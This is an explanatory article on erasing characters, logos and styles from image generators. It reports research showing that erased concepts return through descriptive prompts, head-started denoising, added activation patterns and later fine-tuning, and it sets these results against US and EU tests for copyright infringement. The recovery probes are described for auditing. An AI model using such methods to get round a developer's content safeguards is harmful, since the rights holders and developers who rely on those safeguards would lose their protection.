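# Testing whether a generative model can still evoke a protected work or brand after its removal

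## How a concept is removed from a generator and what can remain

Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, is the editing of a trained image or text generator so that it stops producing a chosen character, artistic style, brand or object. Developers use it because generators learn from huge collections of captioned web images that include copyrighted drawings and company logos. Retraining a large model without those images would be expensive, while an edit usually takes minutes or hours. The target concept is what the edit should remove, and the unedited model is the generator before the edit.

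Testing an edited model only with the target's name can mislead, because the model may still draw the target from a description. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, includes the example of a model edited to remove the Converse logo. The brand reappeared for the prompt "Black canvas high-tops feature the iconic star circle emblem", which leaves out the company's name. Most of the five methods tested did noticeably worse on descriptions like this than on names. Similarly, a model edited against the word "Pikachu" might still draw the character when a prompt describes a plump yellow mouse with red cheeks and a lightning-bolt tail.

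An indirect prompt is a request that can call up the target without naming it. Some indirect prompts are paraphrases, like the Converse one. Others describe the elements of an artist's style. EMMA's prompt for Van Gogh lists starry nights, cypress trees and impasto brushwork (thick, visible paint). A prompt can also combine traits that are ordinary individually but together point to the target, such as red shorts, white gloves, yellow shoes and round black ears for Mickey Mouse. An evocation is an output in which the target is recognisable. The experiments below measure recognition, mostly by software, and do not address whether an evocation infringes anyone's rights.

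### From prompt to picture

Most research on erasure concerns text-to-image diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Both were released in 2022 with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They are well behind current generators, so the percentages below apply less well to newer models.

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. During training, the developer mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε to get x = αx₀ + σε, and trains a neural network to predict ε from the mixture. The numbers α and σ set the amounts of image and noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, often for about 50 steps. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel between noise and image. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026)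 treats both families as one procedure, since both start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update.

The prompt enters by way of a text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Cross-attention layers then let every region of the unfinished image draw on those vectors, and *TRACE* (2025) stresses that this happens at many of the denoising steps. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, write the operation as

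h = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, with K = Wₖe and V = Wᵥe

where e stands for the text vectors and d for the length of the vectors in the layer. Each image region supplies a query Q. The layer compares the query with a key K for every token, the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the weighted mix of the values V. The matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ therefore decide what the word "Pikachu" contributes to the picture, which makes them a natural place to edit.

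On its own the prompt has a fairly weak pull, so the sampler exaggerates it. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt c and with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler uses

guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + s[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

The bracket isolates what the prompt adds, and s, commonly around 7, multiplies it. This is guidance, more exactly classifier-free guidance.

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. Prompt filters score the request before sampling begins, and output filters score the finished image. Some systems also add a safety term to the guidance during sampling. Zheng and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can remove these parts and run the generator without them. Users of a hosted service cannot do that, but Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that filters depend heavily on lists of known patterns,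 which makes them vulnerable to reworded requests. Erasure changes the weights, so the protection is part of the model file. An auditor testing an erasure has to switch the filters off first, because otherwise the filters may be the reason the removed concept doesn't appear in the images.

### Editing the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, runs guidance in reverse. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the unedited model and trains a second copy. Each training step takes a partly denoised image x and obtains two noise predictions from the frozen copy, one with the target's name c and one with the empty prompt. The second copy then learns to match, when it receives the name, the value

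ε(x, ∅) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the same as in guidance, but the sign in front of it is reversed, and η sets the strength of the push. Suppose that along some direction the model predicts 0 for the empty prompt and 1 for the name. With η = 1, the training target for the name is −1. If the empty-prompt prediction stays at 0, a sampler with s = 7 now moves −7 along that direction instead of +7.

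A push of this kind doesn't specify what the model should generate in place of the target. *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) contrasts it with methods that map the target onto a neighbour, such as "grumpy cat" onto "cat", and argues that pushing is more likely to disturb unrelated concepts. The push also acts on the prompts in the training set. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) states formally that erasure methods aim to make images of the target impossible for a limited set of prompts, which implies nothing about prompts outside that set.

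Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which an overlapping team published in 2024, skips gradual training. It computes new versions of Wₖ and Wᵥ in a single calculation, which is what "closed-form" means here. The developer lists the phrases to erase, with text vectors cᵢ, and gives each a replacement value vᵢ, usually the value that the old matrix W assigned to something more general. (What the model ought to draw instead is a choice, and the methods make it differently.) A further list holds phrases to preserve, with vectors pⱼ. UCE then finds the matrix W′ that minimises

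Σ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

so that the erased phrases land on their replacements and the preserved ones stay close to where they were.

A stripped-down version of this edit shows how a description can slip through. Take one name vector c, drop the preservation list, and add a small penalty λ for changing the matrix at all. Minimising ‖W′c − v‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖² gives

W′ = W + (v − Wc)cᵀ / (λ + cᵀc)

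If c has length one and λ is negligible, this reduces to

W′ = W + (v − Wc)cᵀ

For the name itself the result is W′c = v, exactly as intended. Now take a description d, also of length one, whose cosine with the name is 0.4. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Since cᵀd = 0.4,

W′d = Wd + 0.4(v − Wc)

and the description moves only 40% as far as the name does. To see what that can mean for a picture, imagine a score for how strongly a value calls for Pikachu. Let the name score 1 before the edit, the description 0.9 and the replacement 0. After the edit the name scores 0 and the description scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, more than half of its former pull. Whether 0.5 is enough to yield a recognisable Pikachu is something that only the images can settle.

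The same arithmetic can also alter concepts that the edit was not meant to remove. If "Minnie Mouse" had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "Mickey Mouse", an edit against Mickey would move Minnie 80% as far, unless the preservation list prevented it. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* of Moon and colleagues uses this pair as its example of over-erasing. Retention is how well the edited model still produces what it was not meant to lose, and every erasure method sacrifices some retention to suppress its target.

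The example is simplified. A real prompt is a sequence of vectors, and the encoder computes each one in context, so "mouse" beside "yellow" and "electric" gets a different vector from "mouse" alone. The matrix's effect on the picture also depends on softmax weights, many layers and guidance, and preservation terms change the solution. Still, some evidence suggests that distance matters in practice. Nguyen and colleagues collected several vectors that all produced the same concept and erased one of them by fine-tuning (further training). The others, whose cosines with the erased vector ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, also stopped producing the concept. A vector found afterwards, with a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4, still produced it. They tested only five concepts, and their vectors came from a computer search rather than English descriptions, so 0.6 is at best a rough boundary.

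Moon and colleagues (2026) examined wording more directly. From six short phrasings of each target, they built two summaries, one from text vectors and one from the cross-attention outputs h during denoising. They then trained a simple classifier on each summary and tested it on more natural prompts about the target. The classifier built on attention outputs recognised about five times as many of these prompts. Editors like UCE work from text vectors, so a few sample phrasings probably capture only part of what they need to remove. However, the researchers were testing classifiers and drew no conclusion from images.

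MACE (mass concept erasure), from 2024, addresses one complication that the linear example ignores. In the prompt "Pikachu on a sofa", the encoder adds some information about Pikachu to the vector for "sofa", so editing only the name would leave that information in place. MACE first computes a closed-form change to the attention weights so that the neighbouring words contribute what they would if a generic word replaced the name. It then trains a small add-on for each target, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), using masks that mark where the target appears in sample images. The adapter weakens the link between the name and that region. Finally, MACE merges the adapters into one model, so a developer can remove many concepts together.

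Moon and colleagues compared all of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tried to erase three characters (Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear) and the styles of three artists (Van Gogh, Picasso and Frida Kahlo). For each target they used 10,000 prompts, with a vision-language model as an automatic judge of whether the target appeared. The residual rate is the share of outputs in which the target still appears after erasure. To measure retention, they checked nine other concepts from the same category.

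| Moon and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unedited | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters: target appears | 85.5% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Characters: others retained | 66.3% | 31.0% | 33.7% | 48.2% |
| Styles: target appears | 65.5% | 10.3% | 18.9% | 37.2% |
| Styles: others retained | 63.6% | 40.8% | 45.4% | 14.0% |

UCE did far better on characters than the linear example might suggest. This may be partly because the prompts vary the phrasing, which is a weaker test than leaving out the name. Retention still fell sharply, with ESD halving the rate at which the model could draw other characters. UCE did much worse on styles, leaving the target style in more than a third of the outputs and spoiling most of the neighbouring styles.

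Generators that do not use diffusion need other removal techniques. Autoregressive image models, for example, build a picture piece by piece. *ScaleErasure* (2026), a method for such models, intervenes during generation instead of rewriting the weights, and shows results for Pikachu and SpongeBob. A test based only on outputs would still apply to it, although the mechanics described above would not.

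### Gone, or steered around

A low residual rate does not show whether the model has lost the ability to make the picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an edit may have worked. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the target unlikely whatever the prompt. Given the name, sampling still moves towards the target but ends at a near neighbour. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes only how the prompt guides sampling, so the name leads elsewhere but other inputs can still produce the picture.

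The accounts lead to different predictions for sampling that begins close to the target, and Lu and colleagues tested this with ten objects and three styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Given the plain name, every edited model produced the target in at most 4.4% of images, according to a classifier. The researchers then had the unedited model run the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finish the image. The target appeared in 42.7% of images with UCE, 37.8% with the version of ESD that changes only cross-attention, and 32.5% with the version that fine-tunes the denoising network more widely, compared with 78.0% when the unedited model ran every step. It appeared in 1.1% with gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the target less likely. When the unedited model ran the first 10 steps, the rate rose to 62.1% for UCE and 3.2% for gradient ascent.

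The test supports the avoidance account fairly well for UCE and ESD. The unfinished image could already contain the target, leaving the edited model only to tidy it up, but the same head start did very little for the gradient-ascent model. This only partly rules out that explanation, because gradient ascent had also done wider damage. That model produced unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time, against 75.0% for UCE, and a model that draws everything worse will complete any picture worse. The test is therefore weaker evidence that gradient ascent removed the target and little else.

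Another of their tests gives no visual hint. It keeps the prompt, adds random noise after every denoising step, and picks the closest match to the target from several runs. The target reappeared in 21.9% of images for UCE and about 28% to 31% for ESD, against 2.7% for gradient ascent. Results also varied between ordinary samplers. The standard deterministic sampler produced the target close to 0% of the time, whereas common random ones produced it in 13% to 21% of images from the ESD and UCE models. An auditor who tests only one sampler setting could easily miss that the model can still produce the target.

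Zheng and colleagues suggest why edits are incomplete at intermediate steps of generation. Many methods train on half-finished images that the edited model would not produce itself, so the model can still fail to behave as intended on those it does produce. Their own method runs the edited model during training and corrects it on the half-finished images it produces.

Lu and colleagues do not claim that one account fits every method. The STEREO method did well on most of their tests and let through 3.2% after a 5-step head start, but 21.2% after 10 steps. Other researchers have shown that prompts optimised by computer to defeat an edit can recover many concepts that ordinary prompts do not.

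These experiments cover objects and styles. For characters and logos, the best evidence comes from *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026). They measured how the unedited model's internal activity differs between matched prompts, such as a scene with a cat and the same scene with a dog. They then added the strongest parts of that difference to the edited model's activity during generation, without changing its weights or the prompt. After UCE had removed cats, this brought them back in 76% of the test images, while adding a random pattern of matched size brought back none.

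The added pattern mostly failed to bring back characters and logos. Depending on the erasure method, the detector found Pikachu in 0% to 25% of images and the ASICS logo in 0% to 27%. However, it found Spider-Man in 55% after UCE, and Stormtroopers, the armoured soldiers from *Star Wars*, in 78% after one version of ESD. Some of the positive images across the study showed only the texture or a part of the target, so these rates overstate how often the whole target came back. Because the added pattern comes from the unedited model, a recovery shows that the edited model still responds to information about the target, but not that it still stores that information. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a failure applies only to the pattern and the strength they tried.

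### What later training can bring back

Developers and users often train a released model further to teach it a new subject or a house style. If an edit has only redirected the concept's name, some of that training might undo the redirection.

Liu and Zhang deliberately tried to reverse concept removal. They used ten objects from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured how often a classifier recognised the requested object in the generated images. The unedited model scored 74.88%. Two removal methods, ESD and UCE, reduced this to 0.48% and 11.24%. Liu and Zhang then retrained both edited models to produce the removed object, using a version of ESD's objective with the sign reversed. The ESD model reached 76.68%, slightly above the unedited model's score, and the UCE model reached 48.80%. When they instead used DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a model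 a subject from a few reference pictures, the ESD model reached 46.98% and the UCE model 58.25%. Each run took less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the objects were dormant rather than erased. The DreamBooth results do not quite prove this, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new subjects, so a model that had truly lost the golf ball could also relearn it from pictures. A fair comparison would train a model that never had the concept on the same pictures and see which model learns faster. The reversed ESD training is better evidence because it uses noise predictions as its target and needs no reference pictures. However, the paper is ambiguous about whether the edited or the unedited model supplies those predictions, and if it is the unedited one, the training could be copying the concept back. Results also varied widely around the averages.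 UCE had little effect on the golf ball, which still appeared in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth training lowered that to 15%.

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by keeping the target out of the new training images. They trained each edited model on ten other concepts in turn. When the target was a golf ball, these included golf clubs, tennis balls, yoga mats and piano keyboards. They discarded any training image in which a classifier detected the target. The paper's supplement reports how often the target appeared before and after.

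| Target (rate in unedited model) | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu (100%) | 0% → 39% | 3% → 24% | 0% → 2% |
| Golf ball (98%) | 0% → 54% | 0% → 15% | 1% → 11% |
| Van Gogh style (98%) | 8% → 44% | not tested | 31% → 53% |

Pikachu returned in 39% of the ESD model's images after training that should have contained no Pikachu. That is hard to explain unless something about the character had stayed in the weights, and it supports the avoidance account better than the deliberate retraining results do. Small differences in the table are weaker evidence, because the golf-ball and Van Gogh figures are based on only 100 images each. UCE held up well for Pikachu, although it had let through more than any other method in Lu and colleagues' completion test. An edit can apparently be fairly stable under unrelated training even when one kind of probe easily recovers the target, so a good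 result on either test is a poor guide to the result on the other.

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes concept resurgence, in which a forgotten concept can come back as a by-product of additional learning, without any attacker. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, offer a possible mechanism. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, and some heads hardly change when an ordinary model is fine-tuned. After similar fine-tuning of an edited model, the outputs of those heads are closer to the unedited model's than the outputs of other heads are. An edit that relies on them is therefore likely to wear off. Li and colleagues propose leaving the stable heads unchanged during erasure and editing other parts of the model, and they report that erased concepts then return less readily.

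They also want persistence under later training to be a separate criterion, alongside suppression and retention. Zheng and colleagues do not require their method to withstand later training, because someone who can retrain a model can in principle restore anything. That seems right for a determined attacker, but it is less satisfying for a company that trains its own edited model to draw yoga mats and unintentionally restores its ability to draw Pikachu. The residual rate that company measured applies only to the weights it tested, so each round of further training requires a new test.

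## What copyright law counts as copying without exact reproduction

Infringement is narrower than the recognition that a residual rate measures. An output infringes only if it takes enough of the work's protected expression, meaning the original, specific elements that copyright covers. If a viewer recognises a character only from features that anyone is free to use, the output evokes the character without infringing. A picture can infringe even if it matches no existing image of the character.

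US judges have defined inexact copying mostly in disputes over television, films, songs and merchandise. Each of their tests implies something an auditor would have to record, though none was designed for image generators.

### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects an author's expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained why in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions, Inc. v. McDonald's Corporation* (1977), using the example of a hypothetical company that owns the copyright in a cheap plaster statue of a nude. If ownership, access and similarity were enough to prove infringement, every later maker of nude statues would be at risk, because nude statues look alike. Michelangelo's *David* is also just a nude man as an idea, but the sculptor added so much to that idea that even a poor imitation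 could infringe if the work were in copyright.

The line between idea and expression is a matter of degree. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand described a play as a series of patterns that become more general as one leaves out more of its events. At some point the pattern is too general for anyone to own. For Mickey Mouse, the series might run from the particular drawings, to a mouse with round black ears, red shorts, white gloves and yellow shoes, to a cheerful cartoon mouse in clothes, and finally to a mouse. Hand gave no formula for where protection stops, and he later wrote that such decisions must be ad hoc.

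Some ideas can be expressed in very few ways, and copyright then protects only against identical copies. In an earlier case that the *Krofft* judges discussed, a jeweller tried to stop a competitor from selling jewelled bee pins. The jeweller lost because the pins were no more alike than any two jewelled bees would have to be.

Test prompts range from general ideas to specific expression. The prompt "a cartoon mouse" describes only an idea, so a cartoon mouse in the output is not evidence of copying. An auditor therefore needs to know which features of the output go beyond what any picture of the same idea would contain.

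### Copying and taking too much

Lawyers often use "substantial similarity" for two separate requirements. An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit distinguished them in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). The copyright owner must first prove that the defendant copied the work, because someone who independently creates the same thing does not infringe. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so owners usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. Similarities in unprotected elements can also count as evidence of copying. The owner must then prove unlawful appropriation, which means that the works are substantially similar in their protected expression.

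For decades the Ninth Circuit applied an "inverse ratio rule", which let strong evidence of access make up for weaker similarity. The *Krofft* judges relied on the rule, and the *Skidmore* panel abolished it. The panel reasoned that almost everyone now has access to almost everything online, so the rule gave popular works extra protection for being popular. Access can help prove copying but never substantial similarity.

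For a generator, finding Pikachu in the training data helps to show copying, but it doesn't show whether a particular yellow mouse is too close to Pikachu. Independent creation also complicates tests with indirect prompts, because a generator trained without Pikachu might draw much the same animal from a description that omits the name. Testing the unedited model can't show whether it would, because that model was trained on Pikachu too.

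Courts in the Ninth Circuit use a two-part test for substantial similarity, and the copyright owner must satisfy both parts. Under the extrinsic test, a court excludes unprotected elements and compares the specific expressive elements that remain, often with help from experts. Under the intrinsic test, a jury decides without expert help whether an ordinary reasonable observer would find the expression similar. An audit based on the extrinsic test needs a list of protected traits and a record of which ones appear in each output, while one based on the intrinsic test needs ordinary people to look at whole images.

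The judges in *Krofft* introduced the extrinsic test as a comparison of ideas, using criteria such as the type of artwork, the materials and the setting, and they considered it wrong to dissect the expression. By the time of *Skidmore*, dissecting the expression had become the purpose of the test. *Krofft* is still useful for its facts and for the intrinsic test, but a court today would have to separate the protected elements from the unprotected ones before reaching the same result.

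The case concerns *H. R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television series by Sid and Marty Krofft about a boy in a land of costumed creatures. In 1970 an advertising agency approached the Kroffts about basing a McDonald's campaign on the series. The agency later told them the campaign had been cancelled, although it had already won the account and was going ahead. It hired former Krofft employees to design the sets and costumes, and used the series' voice expert for some of the characters.

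McDonald's and the agency admitted copying the idea of a fantasy land full of fanciful characters, but pointed to differences in detail. Pufnstuf wears a yellow and green dragon suit with a cummerbund, while Mayor McCheese wears pink tails and a diplomat's sash. The judges doubted that an ordinary viewer, let alone a child, would notice the cummerbund or the sash. They upheld the jury's finding of infringement because the commercials had captured the "total concept and feel" of the show.

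Overall feel can also count against the copyright owner. Marquette University Law School's *Grapes of Roth, Part II* describes a case from the year before, in which another court compared two stories. After setting aside the stock scenes, the court found the stories' total feel entirely different, and the owner lost.

Courts elsewhere in the country use versions of the ordinary-observer test, which resembles the intrinsic test. According to *Nimmer on Copyright*, the standard treatise, courts have claimed to apply it for over a century, but the correct way to do so is still unclear. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a dispute over popular songs, the New York appeals court asked whether the defendant had taken so much of what pleases lay listeners that he had wrongfully appropriated something belonging to the plaintiff. The relevant listeners or viewers are the work's own audience. The *Krofft*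 judges gave weight to how children would respond, so adult raters may be the wrong panel for a children's character, and a classifier trained to detect Pikachu is even further from an ordinary observer.

In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a New York trial judge applied the ordinary-observer test to a picture with a different subject. Saul Steinberg had drawn a *New Yorker* cover that showed a few Manhattan blocks in detail and the rest of the world shrinking into the distance. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used the same joke but looked towards Europe. The judge accepted that anyone may draw a New Yorker's short-sighted view of the world. However, the poster also had a similar vantage point down a cross street, similar buildings with similar ornaments, a band of blue wash for the sky and a red line at the horizon. He held Columbia liable without a trial, and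 he treated the shared drawing style as part of the expression. An auditor who prompts for "the world as seen from Manhattan" should likewise focus on details the prompt did not specify.

### Filtering before comparing

In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the New York appeals court set out a more orderly method for comparing computer programs. In the abstraction step, the court separates the plaintiff's program into levels of generality, from its overall purpose down to individual lines of code. In the filtration step, it removes from each level what copyright does not cover, such as ideas, public-domain material and choices dictated by efficiency. It then compares only what is left with the defendant's work.

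Courts also filter stories and pictures, removing *scènes à faire*, the stock elements that a genre or setting more or less requires. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) emphasises that courts filter as of the time of the alleged infringement, so the result can change over time. An element may lose protection once everyone uses it as a standard, and a character may gain protection as its author develops it. Copyrights also expire. The black-and-white Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) has been in the public domain in the United States since 2024, so an auditor testing for Mickey has to separate that version's traits from later additions that are still in copyright.

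Filtering out generic traits can change which of two outputs looks closer to a protected character. Suppose an auditor lists ten of the character's traits and decides that six are generic and four are protected. Output A has all six generic traits and none of the protected ones, while output B has one generic trait and three protected ones. Before filtration, A looks closer, with six matches to B's four. After filtration, B looks closer, with three matches to A's none. Courts do not count traits this way, and one elaborate trait may outweigh several minor ones, but a general similarity score can mislead because it includes generic traits.

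The auditor should write the list of distinctive traits before looking at any outputs, because someone who has just seen a yellow mouse will be tempted to count yellow as one of them.

### When copyright covers a character

A character can have protection of its own, separate from any particular drawing or scene. The leading test comes from the Ninth Circuit's *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car, for about $90,000 each. The judges decided that even a car can be a protected character, if it meets three conditions:

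1. It has physical as well as conceptual qualities, as a character in a comic or film usually does.
2. Its author has delineated it well enough for people to recognise it as the same character wherever it appears. Its traits must be consistent, but its appearance may change.
3. It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile has looked very different over the years, and in one 1988 comic it was an armoured tank. The *Towle* judges compared such changes to James Bond swapping his swimming trunks for a tuxedo. The car was always Batman's crime-fighting vehicle, with a bat theme, advanced weapons and far more power than an ordinary car. Godzilla is similarly protected by copyright as a giant, fire-breathing prehistoric dinosaur in the modern world, whatever its exact shape, but a masked magician in standard magician's clothes is not protected.

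The Ninth Circuit applied the same three conditions to the Moodsters, colour-coded characters that each stood for one emotion, and found that they did not qualify either, Business Law Today's *InsideOut* reports. Their creator had sued Disney over the film *Inside Out*. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's commentary on the case, *The Batmobile Is Copyrightable, Your Cute and Fuzzy Characters May Not Be*, cites Hand's remark in *Nichols* that less developed characters get less protection. A company might erase a thinly sketched mascot from a model and still find it in many outputs, without any of those outputs infringing a copyright in the character.

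The conditions determine whether copyright covers a character, but not how closely an output may resemble it. Towle admitted copying the car, so the judges did not apply the substantial similarity test. The second condition is about recognising the character in the owner's own works, not in someone else's output. A high recognition rate for generated images therefore does not replace the test for either copyright protection or substantial similarity.

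To apply the character test, an audit also has to identify which traits stay the same across the character's appearances, and reference pictures from a single film cannot show this. *Towle* gives another reason to use several versions. The replicas in that case copied the cars from a 1966 television series and a 1989 film, both made by other companies under licence. DC Comics could still sue because those cars drew on the character in its comics. A generator that learned a character from licensed toys or film stills could raise the same issue.

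### A likeness without the name

A 1994 car advertisement is the closest of these cases to an indirect prompt. In it, a well-dressed couple in a Honda del Sol flee a helicopter. A villain with metal-encased arms jumps onto the car's roof, and the calm driver releases the detachable roof, throwing him off. The owners of the James Bond films asked a court to stop the broadcasts. Honda responded partly by changing the couple's British accents to American ones and making the music less like the Bond theme.

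In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. American Honda Motor Co* (1995), a judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California sided with the film companies despite those changes. He found that copyright probably covered Bond as the sixteen films had developed him, including traits like his sophistication, dry calm and martinis "shaken, not stirred". For the extrinsic test, he compared the plot, setting, mood, pace, dialogue and characters, and matched details of the advertisement to particular films, such as a villain with metal hands in *Dr. No* and a car with a detachable roof in *Goldfinger*. On the intrinsic test, he thought the average viewer would "immediately think of James Bond".

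The project had also once been called "James Bob", and the casting director had asked talent agencies for "James Bond"-type actors. This evidence of what the advertisers had wanted helped to prove access and undermine Honda's claim of independent creation. The judge was willing to presume access anyway, because the films were so popular.

The district court considered whether viewers would think of Bond only after finding that copyright probably covered the character and the film sequences, so the case does not establish that an advertisement infringes just by reminding viewers of him. The ruling was also a preliminary injunction, so the film companies only had to show that they would probably win. Some of the similarities are weak, since a handsome hero, a beautiful companion and a high-speed chase are common in action films, but the judge said that only the Bond films combined them in this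 way. After *Skidmore*, the film companies might have had to explain that combination more carefully.

A court later relied on *Honda* in a dispute over *Section 6*, a planned spy film that existed mainly as a script. Harvard Law School's *James Bond Victory* (2014) reports that the owners of James Bond sued Universal over the project and that the judge refused to dismiss the claim. The decision did not settle whether the script infringed, but it shows that a claim based on a character's likeness can proceed before anyone has drawn or filmed that likeness.

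*Honda* implies that an audit should check for protected expression as well as names, because an edited model that never prints "007" may still combine Bond's traits. Viewers should judge whether the images evoke Bond, and someone else should check the same images against the list of protected traits, since a tuxedo alone can make a viewer think of Bond.

### When a combination has protection

Copyright can protect the way an author selects and arranges traits that anyone may use, which matters for indirect prompts that combine ordinary features. The *Skidmore* case concerned the opening of Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven" and an earlier instrumental called "Taurus". Both have a descending chromatic line, which moves down by the smallest steps on a piano. The expert for the owner of the "Taurus" copyright identified five shared features in all, including two-note sequences and a steady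 rhythm of eighth notes. Led Zeppelin's expert replied that sharing a two-note sequence was like the words "crab" and "absent" sharing the letters "ab".

The jury found that the band had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not substantially similar under the extrinsic test. On appeal, the owner argued that the trial judge should have told the jury that a combination of common elements can be protected. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the principle but upheld the verdict. The elements must be numerous enough, and their selection and arrangement original enough, for the combination to be an original work. Copyright then protects the pattern they form, so a defendant infringes by taking a substantial amount of that pattern, but not by arranging the elements differently. Otherwise, the judges warned, two very different paintings could count as similar because they shared some colours.

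*Skidmore* did not settle whether copyright protected the pattern in "Taurus". Most of the judges held that the owner had presented five separate similarities to the jury without ever explaining how they fitted together. Two dissenting judges thought the combination had been the owner's main argument all along and that the jury should have heard the rule on combinations. The case is therefore better authority for what an owner must show than for how much originality a combination needs.

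The same reasoning applies to Mickey Mouse's shorts, gloves, shoes and ears. If one figure in an image wears red shorts and another wears white gloves, an auditor using a checklist would mark both traits as present, even though neither figure is Mickey. The auditor has to check whether the traits appear together in the character's particular arrangement, and should record their positions and proportions as well as their presence.

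How close a copy must be to infringe also depends on how many choices the author had. When there were few, copyright is "thin" and only a virtually identical copy infringes. A fictional character usually leaves its author many choices, so its protection is broader. The *Skidmore* majority treated virtual identity as the form substantial similarity takes when there are few choices, while one judge, who agreed with the outcome, considered it a separate and stricter standard. The two views will often lead to the same result. Under either, an auditor needs different similarity thresholds for different targets, with a stricter one for a plain product photograph than for a developed cartoon character.

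### The European test

In the European Union, a national court must decide whether the defendant's product reproduces creative elements of the protected work in a recognisable way. Creative elements are those that reflect the author's free choices, rather than choices dictated by technical needs. The Court of Justice set out this test, which has no separate extrinsic and intrinsic parts, in December 2025 in *Mio* and *konektra*, two joined cases about furniture.

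The Court of Justice's approach differs from American practice on two points. The court treated overall visual impression as a matter for design law rather than the test for copyright, whereas American judges give it a lot of weight under "total concept and feel". It also declined to make the scope of protection depend on how original the work is, so the American distinction between thin and thick copyright does not carry over directly. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a work with few creative elements still leaves a court little to recognise in an alleged copy.

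An output evokes its target when people recognise the target in it, but the European copyright test requires a court to recognise the work's creative elements in the output. A viewer might identify a well-known chair from its generic shape and colour even though the output contains none of the designer's creative choices. An audit for the European market should therefore record which creative elements are recognisable in each output, rather than rely only on a vote about whether the whole picture resembles the target.

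### What extraction shows about copying

Some researchers study copyright by testing what a model has memorised. They say that a model has memorised a training item if they can extract a near-copy of it, and they call the procedure an extraction attack. Haviv and colleagues argue that memorisation is relevant to copying but is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, and they recommend that researchers evaluate outputs.

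Models can memorise material that copyright protects weakly or not at all, such as phone numbers or the generic mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts. Conversely, diffusion models have drawn Super Mario from prompts that did not name him, in pictures that Haviv and colleagues believe were not in the training data. Those pictures may take protected expression, but an auditor who only searched the training images for near-duplicates would miss them.

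Haviv and colleagues' argument about what the model contains is more open to dispute. They point out that attackers often supply much of the answer. In one study, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a language model with other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues compare a model to an encrypted PDF for which nobody has the key. The file holds all the information in the original, but it is arguably not a copy, because nobody can retrieve the work with standard software.

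The comparison between extraction and breaking an encrypted file fits some experiments much better than others. In Lu and colleagues' completion test, the half-finished image could supply part of the answer. Typing "Pikachu" into an unedited generator takes no special knowledge and generally works, which looks more like opening an ordinary file, although the generator usually produces a new drawing rather than a particular file. The ease of prompting weakens the claim that extraction depends on the attacker's effort, but the case for examining outputs still holds.

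The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it in the legal sense, regardless of what the model outputs. A German court also treated memorisation as copying in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. If they are right, a developer could reduce the residual rate to zero and still possess an infringing copy. However, Cooper and Grimmelmann count a training item as memorised only if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it. The experiments in which Pikachu returned after further training do not meet this definition, because they did not show that any training picture could be reconstructed.

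Of the two requirements in *Skidmore*, extraction can help prove copying, but it does not show that the output took protected expression. If a model reproduces an obscure illustrator's drawing almost exactly, it has probably seen that drawing, which is good evidence of copying. Such evidence adds little for a famous character, because courts readily accept access. Outputs can still be decisive in court. In a suit against Meta, authors claimed that its language models repeated parts of their books but presented no outputs that did so. According to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, they therefore could not establish substantial similarity.

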